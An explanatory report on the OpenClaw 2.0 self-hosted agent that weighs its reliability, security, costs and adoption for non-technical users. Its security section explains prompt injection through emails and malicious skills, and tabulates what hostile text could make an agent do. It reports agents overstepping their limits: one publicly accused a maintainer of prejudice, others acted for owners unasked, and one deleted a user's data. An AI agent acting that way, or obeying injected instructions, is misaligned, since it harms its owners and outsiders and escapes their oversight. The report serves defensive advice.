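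The scores for the schedule come from the scheduled-jobs area, since the automation surface also covers features that this job doesn't need. One of these is starting a task in response to an outside event, such as a notification of new mail. The area for event-triggered tasks scores only 68 for quality, and the September tests covered none of its 15 capabilities. Few emails about homework need an answer within minutes, so the parent would do better to have the agent check the inbox on a schedule.

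On the Mac, Telegram has the lowest quality score of the rated parts. OpenClaw considers it mature enough for regular use but says unusual cases, especially with media, need regular testing. Those cases shouldn't matter much for a short text message. But some people stopped getting replies on Telegram and other channels after upgrading to 2.0, so the parent can't assume it will work.

The weakest part is probably access to the mailbox, because none of the 50 surfaces that OpenClaw rates is for email. The parent would have to connect the mailbox through a skill, a plugin or the browser, and the scorecard rates only the general support for these. The skill or plugin may come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue, which is rated Alpha, with 58 for quality and 62 for completeness. The OpenClaw project still wants evidence on whether people can install, trust, update and roll back what they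 get there.

Mail access may work well even though it has no rating, but the parent has to find out, for example, whether the mailbox sign-in expires and what the agent does when it can't log in. OpenClaw rates security separately, but none of the six areas in that rating deals specifically with hostile instructions in a message, so it doesn't show whether the agent can safely read the emails.

### The same job on Windows with a local model

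On native Windows with a local model, two of the seven parts drop to Alpha. Windows itself has the lowest quality score, 58. According to OpenClaw, the command line and Gateway basically work there, but its documentation still recommends WSL for the full experience.

The long-term-support mark doesn't help with this job. On native Windows, only the command line has the mark, although its quality score of 54 is the lowest of the four areas. The area for managing the Gateway, which has to keep the agent running, scores 59 and doesn't have the mark.

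Switching to WSL raises the rating for this part from Alpha to Beta, with 69 for quality, 79 for completeness and support in five of six areas. However, installation is harder for someone who has never used Linux. The Windows app might be easier, but its scores are outdated, so they don't show whether it works.

OpenClaw says it rates local models Alpha because results vary widely with the user's computer and software. The entry for local models lists Ollama, vLLM, SGLang and LM Studio, but not llama.cpp, which the guided setup has used since version 2026.9.2. The entry's scores also haven't changed since June. The newer setup, which checks that the model can use a tool, may therefore be better than the rating suggests.

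A slow model is acceptable for this job because nobody is waiting for the reply. A more serious problem is that the guided setup recommends text-only models. If the school sends a scanned letter or a photo of the timetable, the agent could miss the homework even if every part works as intended.

### Why the ratings do not add up

The scores are judgements, not success rates, so combining them doesn't give the chance that an alert arrives. For example, multiplying the six quality scores for the Mac gives 18%, while averaging them gives about 76%.

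To calculate how reliable the job is, the parent would need to know how often each part works. If each of the seven parts worked on 99% of days and failed independently, all seven would work on 0.99⁷ of days, or about 93%. Something would then be broken on about 14 of 200 school days. If each part worked on 99.9% of days, that would fall to one or two.

Real failures often happen together. For example, a sleeping Mac stops both the Gateway and the schedule. If all the 1% failures fell on the same days, the job would still work on 99% of days. If no two fell on the same day, it would work on 93%. The ratings can't narrow this range because they don't include a failure rate for any of the parts.

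Messages can also get lost between two parts that both seem to work. Before version 2.0, a busy Gateway could silently drop queued replies, so the parent might not get an alert even though the Gateway was running and Telegram was connected. Version 2.0 fixed this fault and also began reporting a channel as unhealthy when incoming messages no longer got through.

The scorecard rates the code that carries messages between the Gateway and the channels as Beta, with scores of 76 for quality and 79 for completeness. However, the September tests covered only eight of the 30 capabilities for outgoing messages. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a scheduled job on this Mac, with this mailbox and model, delivers a Telegram message.

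The model may also read an email correctly but wrongly treat it as unimportant. The OpenAI rating covers functions such as signing in, sending requests and using tools, but not how well the model picks out the emails a parent needs to see.

### A setup to start with

For a first job like this one, the ratings favour a Mac or Linux computer that stays on, an OpenAI model, a scheduled check and Telegram. Linux has more long-term support than the Mac, but the two are only a point apart on each score, too little to justify buying another computer. The Anthropic and OpenAI scores are also close, so someone who already pays for Claude has little reason to switch.

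WSL is the better choice for Windows users who can manage the installation or have someone to help. A family that doesn't want to send its email to a model provider needs a local model, which is a feature rated Alpha. Using a Mac or Linux computer avoids relying on a second Alpha feature, native Windows support.

The browser app's Beta rating matters less here because the alerts go through Telegram, and the phone apps are optional for the same reason. The parent needs the browser app, or another way of talking to the agent, only to set up and change the job.

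Before relying on the agent, the parent should send a test email about homework to the inbox from another address and wait for the scheduled check. This test covers the whole job, including the mailbox, and is worth repeating after every update.

It also helps to have the agent send a Telegram message with the subject and time of the newest email in the inbox every evening, even when there is no school news. If the message doesn't come, or the email it names is several days old, the parent knows to check the agent. For the first few weeks, the parent should keep reading the school's emails to see whether the agent picks the right ones.

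## How safe is the agent for people who cannot administer it?

The ratings don't establish how far to trust the agent with private email. The release post's iPad question, in which the agent finds the receipt and messages your brother, is a good test case. Each extra place the agent can reach gives it another way to do harm, even if, as OpenClaw says, the task reaches across more places "without becoming harder to use".

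### What it takes to answer a brother

For this job, the agent has to read iMessage conversations, search a mailbox and send a message in its owner's name. The job may not require running any commands on the Gateway's computer, but OpenClaw says that by default the agent can do so without asking.

| What the agent can do | What a mistake could do | What a hostile email could make it do |
|---|---|---|
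| Search the mailbox | Find the wrong receipt | Look up private mail that has nothing to do with the question |
| Read iMessage conversations | Confuse two people or two requests | Collect what friends and relatives have written |
| Send messages as the owner | Send the whole receipt, with a home address, to the wrong person | Send private information to a stranger, or ask relatives for money |
| Run commands | Delete or change files | Do almost anything the owner's user account can do |

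A thief with a stolen credential can do harm without misleading the agent. With the mailbox sign-in, the thief can read the mail from elsewhere and, because many websites send password resets by email, get into other accounts too. A stolen model key lets someone else run up the owner's bill. Someone who got into the Gateway could use every account the agent can use. Deleting OpenClaw afterwards doesn't cancel any of these credentials, so the owner has to revoke them with each service.

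Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) points out that the agent needs broad access to files, passwords and browser data to work as intended. The company sells security products, but it is right about this. For example, the agent can't find an emailed receipt without access to the mailbox.

The agent also affects other people's privacy. iMessage encrypts messages between devices, but flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat* argues that this protects much less once an agent reads the chats in plain text. Anyone looking at an unlocked Mac can read them too, but OpenClaw may also save the text in a transcript and send it to a model provider, and the brother never agreed to either.

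The school-email agent can do more than the parent has asked of it, although its task of watching one inbox and reporting to one place makes it seem much safer. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and channels by default. Unless someone restricts it, an agent set up to report homework can also write to other people.

### How an email can mislead the agent

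A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email as text, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding hostile instructions in something the agent will read. A search for "iPad" might return the receipt, a few adverts and a stranger's email containing instructions meant for AI agents, which the agent will read even if the owner never opens it.

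Restricting who can message the agent doesn't fully protect it. OpenClaw warns that emails, web pages and attachments can contain malicious instructions even if only the owner can message the agent.

Version 2.0 limits the length of text from web searches, plugins and other network tools, cleans it up, and marks it as untrusted before the model sees it. This should help, but OpenClaw says hostile material can still influence the model.

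OpenClaw calls smaller and older models "markedly easier to steer", so a family that picks a small local model to keep its email away from a provider may be easier to attack by email. A strong hosted model is probably safer if the agent can run commands and message anyone, but a local model makes more sense if the agent is tightly limited.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project closes reports of prompt injection, in which hostile text misleads the model, unless the attack also got past a permission, a sign-in or a sandbox. There is a case for this, since no ordinary patch can make a model immune, and the project can do more by limiting what a misled model can reach. But a newcomer who has kept the defaults has few such limits, so an attack could do serious damage without getting past any of them. The newcomer shouldn't expect a fix, because OpenClaw would not count that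 as a vulnerability.

Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. Willison (2026) describes an account that proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Willison concluded that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw, though part of the evidence was the lobster and crab emoji in its profile.

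Other stories are harder to check. United Nations University mentions an agent that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance refusal without being asked, and another that created a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches. These anecdotes can't show how often this happens. But in all three cases the agent apparently used access it already had to send something to outsiders, and a person could have stopped it if their approval had been required first.

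### Three weaknesses in version 2.0

Much of the criticism of 2.0 concerns sandboxing, stored secrets and shared sessions. The project's own documentation largely supports that criticism on all three.

**Sandboxing is off by default.** TechSpot noted this at the release, and it hasn't changed. With version 2.0, administrators can now require a separate sandbox for each guest, and sessions on another machine can run in containers. Neither option affects someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and uses it alone.

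Leaving sandboxing off by default is understandable. If the user turns it on without choosing a method, OpenClaw uses Docker, a program for running software in containers, and most newcomers don't have Docker. A sandboxed agent also can't freely use the owner's files and programs, which is much of the reason for having an agent. But without a sandbox, a command run by a misled agent has the same access as the owner's user account.

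A sandbox would also help only partly in the iPad example. It limits what the agent's code can reach on the computer, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing a mailbox or messaging account it is allowed to use.

**OpenClaw doesn't encrypt stored secrets.** Version 2.0 introduced a Secret Store for passwords and keys, but anyone who gets past the computer's file permissions can read them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* criticised earlier versions for keeping every API key in one plain-text file that every skill could read. Credentials are now spread across several files and databases, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, which advises users to assume that anything in the `.openclaw` folder may be private. A malicious program running under the same user account could still read most of these credentials.

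The handling of secrets in use has improved. The agent can ask for a password through a masked form, and OpenClaw can then insert it into an approved web request without showing it to the model, so a hostile email can't get the model to reveal it. This protection covers only certain encrypted web requests made from the Gateway, not those made from containers or other machines. A separate setting lets the agent's commands read a secret value, which they can then print or send.

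Encrypting the credential store would protect a copied file or a lost backup, but it would do less against malware on the same computer. An agent that works overnight has to be able to unlock its own credentials, and malware could probably unlock them the same way. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which provides some of the same benefit by protecting a stolen laptop that is switched off. Anyone who copied the `.openclaw` folder to another disk before upgrading should encrypt that disk too.

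Auth0 argues that the answer is delegation, in which a service gives the agent a limited permission instead of a reusable key. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument fits the receipt example. An agent with permission only to read a mailbox can't send mail from it, even if a hostile message misleads the agent.

**Shared sessions are meant for people who already trust one another, and don't protect them from each other.** Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, notes that after someone loses access, the app can briefly show that they still have it, until the page refreshes or the Gateway refuses the action. Incognito sessions don't hide anything from the person running the Gateway, who can watch the work live.

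This is a bigger issue now that conversations are open by default to other agents on the same Gateway. Sandboxing an agent restricts what it can read, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts.

### The project's answer

OpenClaw's answer to most of these criticisms is that each Gateway has one trust boundary, within which everyone is assumed to trust one another. A Gateway can serve one person or a group whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate computers or at least under separate user accounts.

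Within that boundary, OpenClaw recommends deciding who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assuming the model can be manipulated. It says most failures are simply cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

This position is clear and honest, and better than promising a separation between users that the software can't provide. It also suits a couple who share everything, or one person with one computer. Email is the difficulty, because the boundary determines who may instruct the agent but doesn't stop strangers' words from reaching it when it opens a message. Protection then depends on limiting what a manipulated model can do, and the defaults are most permissive there.

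Approvals are meant to help protect people who cannot administer the agent, and 2.0 made them much stricter. Each approval now covers one exact request from one person in one session. If a script changes after someone has reviewed it, OpenClaw checks again before running it. A scheduled job can have standing permission to run one command, and the owner can withdraw that permission later. Removing a paired device also ends its old access.

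But a newcomer may never see an approval request, because OpenClaw normally runs commands without asking. Upgrading doesn't automatically make the settings stricter either, since existing sessions without a permission mode keep their earlier settings. OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for the owner's intentions and recommends sandboxes and separate machines for stronger protection.

Plugin controls are also limited. Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip the capability review, and older plugins that were already enabled keep their access. For other plugins, the review shows which capabilities a plugin would use but not whether its code is safe, so a person who can't read code has to rely on the publisher's reputation.

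### Which protections work without the user's understanding?

The protections that help a newcomer most are the ones that work before anyone has to make a decision:

| Protection | On by default? | What the user has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer | Yes, on ordinary installations | Nothing, until they want remote access |
| Setup refuses to open the Gateway to the network without authentication | Yes | Nothing |
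| Unknown people who message the agent get a pairing code | On most channels | Not to approve a stranger |
| Group chats need to be on an approved list | Usually | Who is in the group |
| OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted | Yes, for network tools | Nothing, but it may fail |
| OpenClaw removes recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts | Yes, always | That it can miss some |
| Review of an outside plugin's capabilities | Yes, for new installations | What the capabilities mean |
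| Approval of commands | No | What each command does |
| Sandbox | No | How to install and configure it |
| Separate Gateways | No | Whom to trust, and how to run two |

The first row has exceptions. The container images open the Gateway to the network by default, so someone who follows a Docker tutorial for safety also has to set up authentication. A few workplace channels also treat every workspace member as trusted.

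On the whole, OpenClaw keeps strangers out well without the owner's help, but it does much less to restrain the agent once it is running. The limits on the agent need someone to configure them or to judge a request, which people who cannot administer the software are least able to do.

Fortune (2026) reported much the same concern in February. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher it interviewed, credited OpenClaw with trying to keep users alert but thought most average users were unlikely to understand the problems fully. He also said that giving such systems more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. The default settings have improved since then, but that trade-off remains.

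The command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for risky settings and can fix some of them. It is worth running after setup and after any change to remote access. The audit can't determine whether a homework agent needs access to the whole mailbox, so a parent has to judge that. It also reports some risky defaults only as information because OpenClaw's developers consider them normal.

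### What researchers found in 2026

The best-known figures concern malicious skills on ClawHub. An agent that follows such a skill's instructions can run harmful commands or hand over credentials. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 (about 12%) to be malicious, according to HackerNoob.tips. That article is a weak source because an AI assistant running on OpenClaw wrote it, but Auth0 also gives the figure of 341.

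By February the count of malicious skills had passed 800, about 20% of the catalogue, according to Auth0, which implies a catalogue of roughly 4,000 skills. If the two counts used the same method, about 460 of the roughly 1,150 skills added in between were malicious, or 40%. More likely, researchers also found some older ones they had missed. These are shares of the skills on offer, not of the skills people installed, so a user who picked one popular skill did not necessarily face a 20% risk.

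Many of the malicious skills belonged to a campaign called ClawHavoc, which targeted the plain-text credentials that OpenClaw then kept in a single file. CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026) counts 335 packages in the campaign. Two later changes should help. OpenClaw now ties its safety verdict on a skill to the exact publisher and version, and skills that ClawHub installs from GitHub must name a fixed version of the code, so a publisher can't quietly replace it. No comparable count has been made since 2.0, so it is unclear whether the catalogue is cleaner.

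Other figures concern installations that were reachable from the internet:

| Source | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CoClaw | More than 30,000 exposed installations vulnerable to takeover | Second-hand, from an opinion article |
| HackerNoob.tips | More than 40,000 exposed installations | AI-written, from about the same time |

The two numbers may come from different scans or different days. Being reachable doesn't mean that an installation lacked a password or that anyone broke in. There was still a real danger, because a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take control after the owner clicked a single link. The project fixed it quickly. HackerNoob.tips blames an exposed default for part of the problem. Ordinary installations now accept only local connections, so most newcomers should no longer appear in such counts by accident.

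In February, Meta and other AI companies restricted the use of OpenClaw over security fears, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). Those companies have their own security staff, unlike a family at home. CoClaw says the Dutch data protection authority warned against running OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data. A home computer with the family's email, photos and bank documents is such a system.

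These figures all date from before 2.0. They are also little help in judging the most likely harms to an ordinary user, such as a message sent to the wrong person or an email that misleads the agent. The way OpenClaw works is better evidence about those harms.

### The safest way to start

A separate computer or a container protects the files on the owner's main machine. Docker, for example, published instructions in February for running OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine that keeps API keys away from the agent. This setup is stronger than OpenClaw's default, but it requires the command line. It also doesn't protect the family's main email account if the owner connects it to the agent. For most people, limiting which accounts the agent can use is easier than isolating it, and probably prevents more harm.

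The school-email agent is a good first job if the parent makes a few changes:

- **Give the agent its own mailbox.** A filter in the family's normal email can forward only messages from the school. The agent then never sees bank emails, password resets or most messages from strangers. Someone could still fake the school's address, but that takes more effort than sending an ordinary email.
- **Give it its own user account on the computer.** OpenClaw recommends this for agents shared within a company, along with not signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager. The advice makes just as much sense at home. On a Mac, the account has to stay logged in for the agent to keep working.
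- **Let it write only to the parent.** This means restricting the messaging tool to one Telegram conversation.
- **Take away commands and files.** OpenClaw publishes ready-made settings for an agent that can send messages but can't use files or the command line, and 2.0 added instructions for a restricted Gmail reader. If the mail connection needs a command, the parent can approve that exact command for the scheduled job.
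- **Install no skills from ClawHub.** The features that come with OpenClaw are a better place to begin.

These limits would prevent the agent from searching the family's correspondence or writing to relatives. A hostile email could still make it miss some homework or send the parent a false alert, so the parent should open the school's original email before clicking a link or paying for a trip.

Anyone can set up the separate mailbox. The restrictions on tools and messaging are harder to set up because they involve OpenClaw's settings and possibly its configuration file. Someone who can't make those changes should ask a person who can, and have that person recheck the settings after major updates. Without that help, it is better to try OpenClaw on a spare computer with no private accounts, or to wait.

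The iPad question can come later, and it doesn't need iMessage. The owner can forward the receipt to the agent's mailbox when it arrives, ask the agent about it when the brother writes, and type the reply themselves.

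## Can a self-hosted agent reach mainstream users?

Steinberger's aim of building "an agent that even my mum can use" suggests testing whether people without technical skills can set up a useful job, such as the school-email alerts, keep it running for months and afford it. Popularity among programmers doesn't show that they can, because programmers can repair a failed update themselves and already know what an API key is.

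### What the adoption figures count

OpenClaw's most quoted figure is its number of GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that anyone with an account can add with one click. OpenClaw had 247,000 on 2 March 2026, 363,000 in April, according to UN University Campus Computing Centre's *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026), and about 388,000 when 2.0 came out. By early October it had over 390,000, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post. The project gained 116,000 stars in under two months in the spring, then took at least four months to gain the next 25,000.

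Some slowdown in new GitHub stars is natural, since each account can star a project only once. But attention had clearly faded by the summer, and the trade site Techzine asks in a headline in *OpenClaw 2.0*, its collected coverage, whether the release will make OpenClaw relevant again. Stars are a poor measure of interest among ordinary users, because few people who don't write software have a GitHub account.

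ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week, but its headline treats each download as a person. A package's download count normally rises whenever a computer fetches it, including for updates and automated tests. At the project's old pace of one release every 2.2 days, one installation that took every update would have added about three downloads a week.

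The closest thing to a count of running copies comes from security research. The UN University Campus Computing Centre reports that 135,000 installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026, while other sources give counts of 30,000 and 40,000. Scans like this miss every Gateway that accepts only local connections, and they can't show whether programmers or mainstream users set up the ones they find. In March, United Nations University described OpenClaw as running on "millions of ordinary machines" but gave no count.

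There appears to be no public count of OpenClaw's ordinary users, active installations or phone app installs, and no survey of how many people without technical skills have tried it. The test requires knowing how many of them were still using it three months later, and nobody outside the project can estimate that from stars or downloads.

### What it costs to keep an agent running

The Gateway itself can run on a modest computer. ClawBeat's *How to self-host your own AI agent* (2026), a summary of a TechRadar guide, gives a minimum of 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of storage, whether on a home computer, a rented server or a network storage box. An old laptop could run it. A small computer that draws 10 watts uses about 7 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs a dollar or two in most places.

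The model usually costs more. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average English word, with separate charges for the text sent to the model and the text it generates. An agent sends a lot of text because each request repeats the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far.

Suppose a light user has the agent check an inbox four times a day. Each check takes three requests of 20,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in all. A heavy user gives the agent 20 tasks a day, each with ten requests of 40,000 tokens and 4,000 tokens of writing. At the late-November prices in OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a 30-day month would cost:

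| Model | Price per million tokens, read and written | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.78 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $16 | $504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $31 | $1,008 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $78 | $2,520 |

These bills assume full price for all text. Anthropic charges much less for text it has processed in the previous few minutes, so the repeated part of each request can cost less. If only the first request in each task contained new text, the Opus bills would fall to about $15 and $211, and the Sonnet bills to about $8 and $127. Real savings would be a little smaller because every step adds some new text.

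The choice of model therefore affects the cost far more than electricity does. A fresh setup with Claude uses Opus 5.5 by default, which costs 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5. A newcomer has no particular reason to change the default, and one reason to keep it is OpenClaw's warning that hostile text can steer smaller models more easily.

Background activity can also cost more than the work the owner asks for. By default, the agent checked a list of standing tasks every 30 minutes, according to United Nations University's March account. If each check sent 20,000 tokens, the checks would cost about $115 a month on Opus, or $3 on Haiku, before the agent did anything useful. The discount for resending recent text wouldn't apply, because the stored copy expires after five minutes. The blog post that ClawBeat summarised calls this the "token tax" and argues that a simple script could do many of these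 jobs.

OpenClaw's browser app estimates spending, but it shows what Anthropic actually charged only if the user adds a separate administrator key, so a newcomer is better off checking the provider's own website.

Running the model at home removes this bill but requires a better computer. ClawBeat's *The OpenClaw Setup Nobody Talks About* (2026), again a summary of a blog post, recommends a mini PC with 16 to 32 GB of memory and models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. The largest of these models would not fit in that memory. Even at four bits per parameter, a common way of shrinking models, 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB, and processing text requires more. A smaller model would fit, though it may be slow and make more mistakes.

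The owner also has to install updates, make backups and notice when the alerts stop. Hobbyists won't mind spending an hour a month on this, but for most people the time is probably a bigger obstacle than a $15 bill.

### Can a subscription pay for it?

A flat monthly fee would remove most of the worry about bills, and the 2.0 setup checks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription. But the provider decides whether a subscription can be used with an outside agent, and Anthropic changed its position on this repeatedly in 2026.

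Until early April, a $20 Claude plan could run an agent day and night. Then Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced that users of outside agents would have to pay by the token or buy "extra usage", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic staff told the OpenClaw team that OpenClaw could again use Claude through the Claude command-line program, according to a minor source, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026).

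In May, Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that the credit would pay for usage at full token prices and that any unused part would expire. At those prices, $20 would have covered the light user's $15 Opus bill but lasted the heavy user less than three days.

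Anthropic paused that plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. For now, third-party apps still draw on the subscription's ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October the company added monthly credits for usage billed by the token to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but the credits didn't change what a subscription sign-in covers.

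Anthropic's general rules are more restrictive. *Legal and compliance* limits subscription sign-ins to ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other apps. Outside developers may not offer Claude sign-in in their own products or send requests through their users' plans. OpenClaw stays fairly close to these rules when it runs the user's own copy of Claude Code, which keeps control of the sign-in. But it also lets users paste in a long-lived subscription token and then contacts Anthropic directly, which looks harder to reconcile with the rules. Users can run OpenClaw on a Claude plan today, but that may no longer be possible next year.

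ChatGPT subscriptions work with OpenClaw through Codex. In April, the blog post *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* (2026) noted that this route used the subscription's allowance without separate billing. OpenClaw's June documentation also lists Codex as a subscription option, along with plans from the Chinese providers Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Neither source commits OpenAI to keeping the route open. OpenAI's ties to the project give it reasons to do so, but it now also sells a competing agent.

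When a provider changes its terms, a setup that depends on a subscription can become expensive or stop working. If Claude Code can't run, OpenClaw reports a failure and doesn't switch to token billing without asking. That protects the owner from a surprise bill, but the school alerts stop until someone chooses another model. Anthropic can also change the billing without an update to OpenClaw, so the software may not warn the owner. In June, OpenClaw recommended paying by the token for automation that several people depend on.

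### The case for owning the agent

Anthropic's changes are also the best argument for self-hosting, because OpenClaw users who lost their cheap access in April could switch to another provider and keep the agent, its instructions and its channels. The release post argues more generally that OpenClaw doesn't require people to trust one company or one model, and that it offers them software they can "actually own".

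Privacy is another common reason to self-host an agent. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* points out that with hosted agents such as ChatGPT Work, all files and prompts go through servers the user doesn't control. The argument is sound for someone who runs a local model, but if the agent uses a hosted model, self-hosting gives the owner control over storage and settings more than privacy.

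The phone apps also help once a Gateway is running somewhere, and so does the community. One release attracted 569 new contributors, so the project has plenty of people who can explain an error message. But they can't see a family's mailbox, and nobody is obliged to answer right away when the alerts stop.

If a technically minded relative installs OpenClaw and maintains it every month, a parent who never opens a terminal could use it happily for years. Many families have always run their home computers this way. This arrangement would satisfy Steinberger's aim for his own mother, but it limits OpenClaw to households that have an administrator.

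Reviewers have mostly doubted that mainstream users could manage OpenClaw. Before 2.0, the newsletter Platformer praised its flexibility and open licence but judged it too complex and risky for casual users. United Nations University reports that one of the project's own maintainers told people who didn't understand the command line that it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

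Version 2.0's shorter setup and rebuilt browser app remove some of the complexity for mainstream users, but it returns when something breaks or the user wants to restrict the agent. The security risk has changed less. The day after the release, The Register concluded that OpenClaw had become easier to install but was still not secure by default.

Even a favorable review assumes a fairly capable owner. *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy* repeats a Reddit comparison of OpenClaw to Linux, which is more open but needs more repair, and Codex to macOS. It then tells readers that in the first week they should check the agent's instruction file, decide whether the agent may learn from old conversations, and turn on the sandbox. The decision about learning matters because a wrong conclusion that the agent stores in memory can affect many later tasks.

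### What hosted agents take off the user's hands

Meta released its own agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, nine days after OpenClaw 2.0. The company had earlier wanted a consumer version of OpenClaw, partly because the original was "far too complicated for most non-technical users", according to The Information, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*.

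Nat Friedman, who leads product work at Meta's AI lab, said Muse was "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw and that the aim was to bring the same experience to billions of people, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Meta kept the name of the file that defines an agent's personality, and the main thing it removed was the Gateway in the user's home.

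Muse had over 500,000 users in its first week and more than 250,000 a day, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarises The Decoder. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a WIRED review, reports over 900,000 downloads for the same week. If both are right, Muse had nearly twice as many downloads as users, even though it doesn't release a new version every other day.

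But those users sent about two million prompts, or four each, so many of them were probably just trying it out. Muse was also free and had Instagram and WhatsApp to promote it. The figures show that ordinary people are curious about personal agents, but the product is too new for anyone to know whether people will keep using it for months.

Meta also handles decisions that OpenClaw leaves to its owner. Each Muse user gets an isolated virtual machine. A separate system, Sentinel, checks each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives worried that people asked to approve everything would approve without reading, so Muse does lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again.

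Even experts need such defaults. In February, an OpenClaw agent deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, who leads AI safety work at Meta. Axios says it deleted files from her Mac, while Gizmodo says it deleted her inbox.

Muse's price is hard for OpenClaw to compete with. Muse's free tier provides about 100 million tokens a week, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), though users have to enter a payment card. The heavy user in the cost table uses about 57 million tokens a week. That costs $211 to $1,008 a month on OpenClaw with Opus, and would be free on Muse, at least for as long as Meta subsidises it. The models differ, so the work may not be equally good.

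Muse has a free tier, but WIRED's reviewer objected, according to ClawBeat's summary, that it kept asking for more personal information, used people's data for training by default and offered no way to turn its memory off completely. Amazon blocked Muse from its site over data security. People who rely on a hosted agent have little say in such disputes or in what happens to the free tier.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* (2026) describes as always-on agents. Each has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026), so nobody has to leave a laptop running. OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that users can reach them by text message or through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. Dots are for paying customers (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent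 'Dots'*, 2026), but people with free accounts can use another OpenAI agent, ChatGPT Work, in the desktop app (Engadget, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*).

Early accounts of dots are favourable but come from people who are comfortable with technology. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that he was using his more and more within days. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) read OpenAI's email several times and struggled to see what was new, because he already had AI connected to his documents and calendar, but he began to see the difference after a few days. A parent might well have the same trouble, because hosting removes the administration but people still have to think of a job worth giving to an agent.

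### Managed OpenClaw, and whether it is still self-hosted

People don't have to choose between running a Gateway at home and switching to Muse. Other organisations can run OpenClaw for them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the Gateway | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw at home | The user | Everything, including updates and backups |
| OpenClaw on a rented server | The user, on a company's machine | Everything except looking after the hardware |
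| KiloClaw, a managed service | The company Kilo | Start updates from Kilo's dashboard |
| UN University's sandbox | The university | Sign in, and add keys for extra services |
| Muse or dots | Meta or OpenAI | Sign in and connect accounts |

KiloClaw is the most direct substitute for a home installation, because the user gets the same browser app while OpenClaw runs on someone else's computer. However, Kilo's *OpenClaw Control UI* tells customers to update with "Redeploy" on Kilo's dashboard, because the app's update button may break their installation. A newcomer who follows OpenClaw's own guide could easily get this wrong.

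The university's version is the best documented. The UN University Campus Computing Centre found that installation was a barrier, as it was in this test, because the people who approve budgets could not try OpenClaw without installing it. In the centre's sandbox, they sign in with a work or Google account and get a private workspace in about a minute. A shared model is ready to use, so nobody needs a key to start. Each workspace has its own storage and can contact only approved services, and the worst an agent can normally do is ruin files that the user put there.

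The university's system also avoids the need to keep a computer running all the time for each user. It shuts down a workspace after 30 idle minutes and restarts it three minutes before its next scheduled job. Infrastructure for the 300 to 400 registered users costs the university under $450 a month, or at most about $1.50 per user, partly because most users are idle at any moment. That figure probably excludes the cost of the staff who built and maintain the system, and perhaps the cost of the university's own computers that run the models.

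One of the sandbox's examples is close to the school-email job. A small program watches a Gmail inbox and forwards matching messages to Slack, and the agent runs only when the user wants to change the rules. This is cheaper and more dependable than having a model read the inbox all day. It also shows that little of the job needs an agent. If a school always writes from the same address, a parent could get most of the benefit from an ordinary mail filter and a phone notification.

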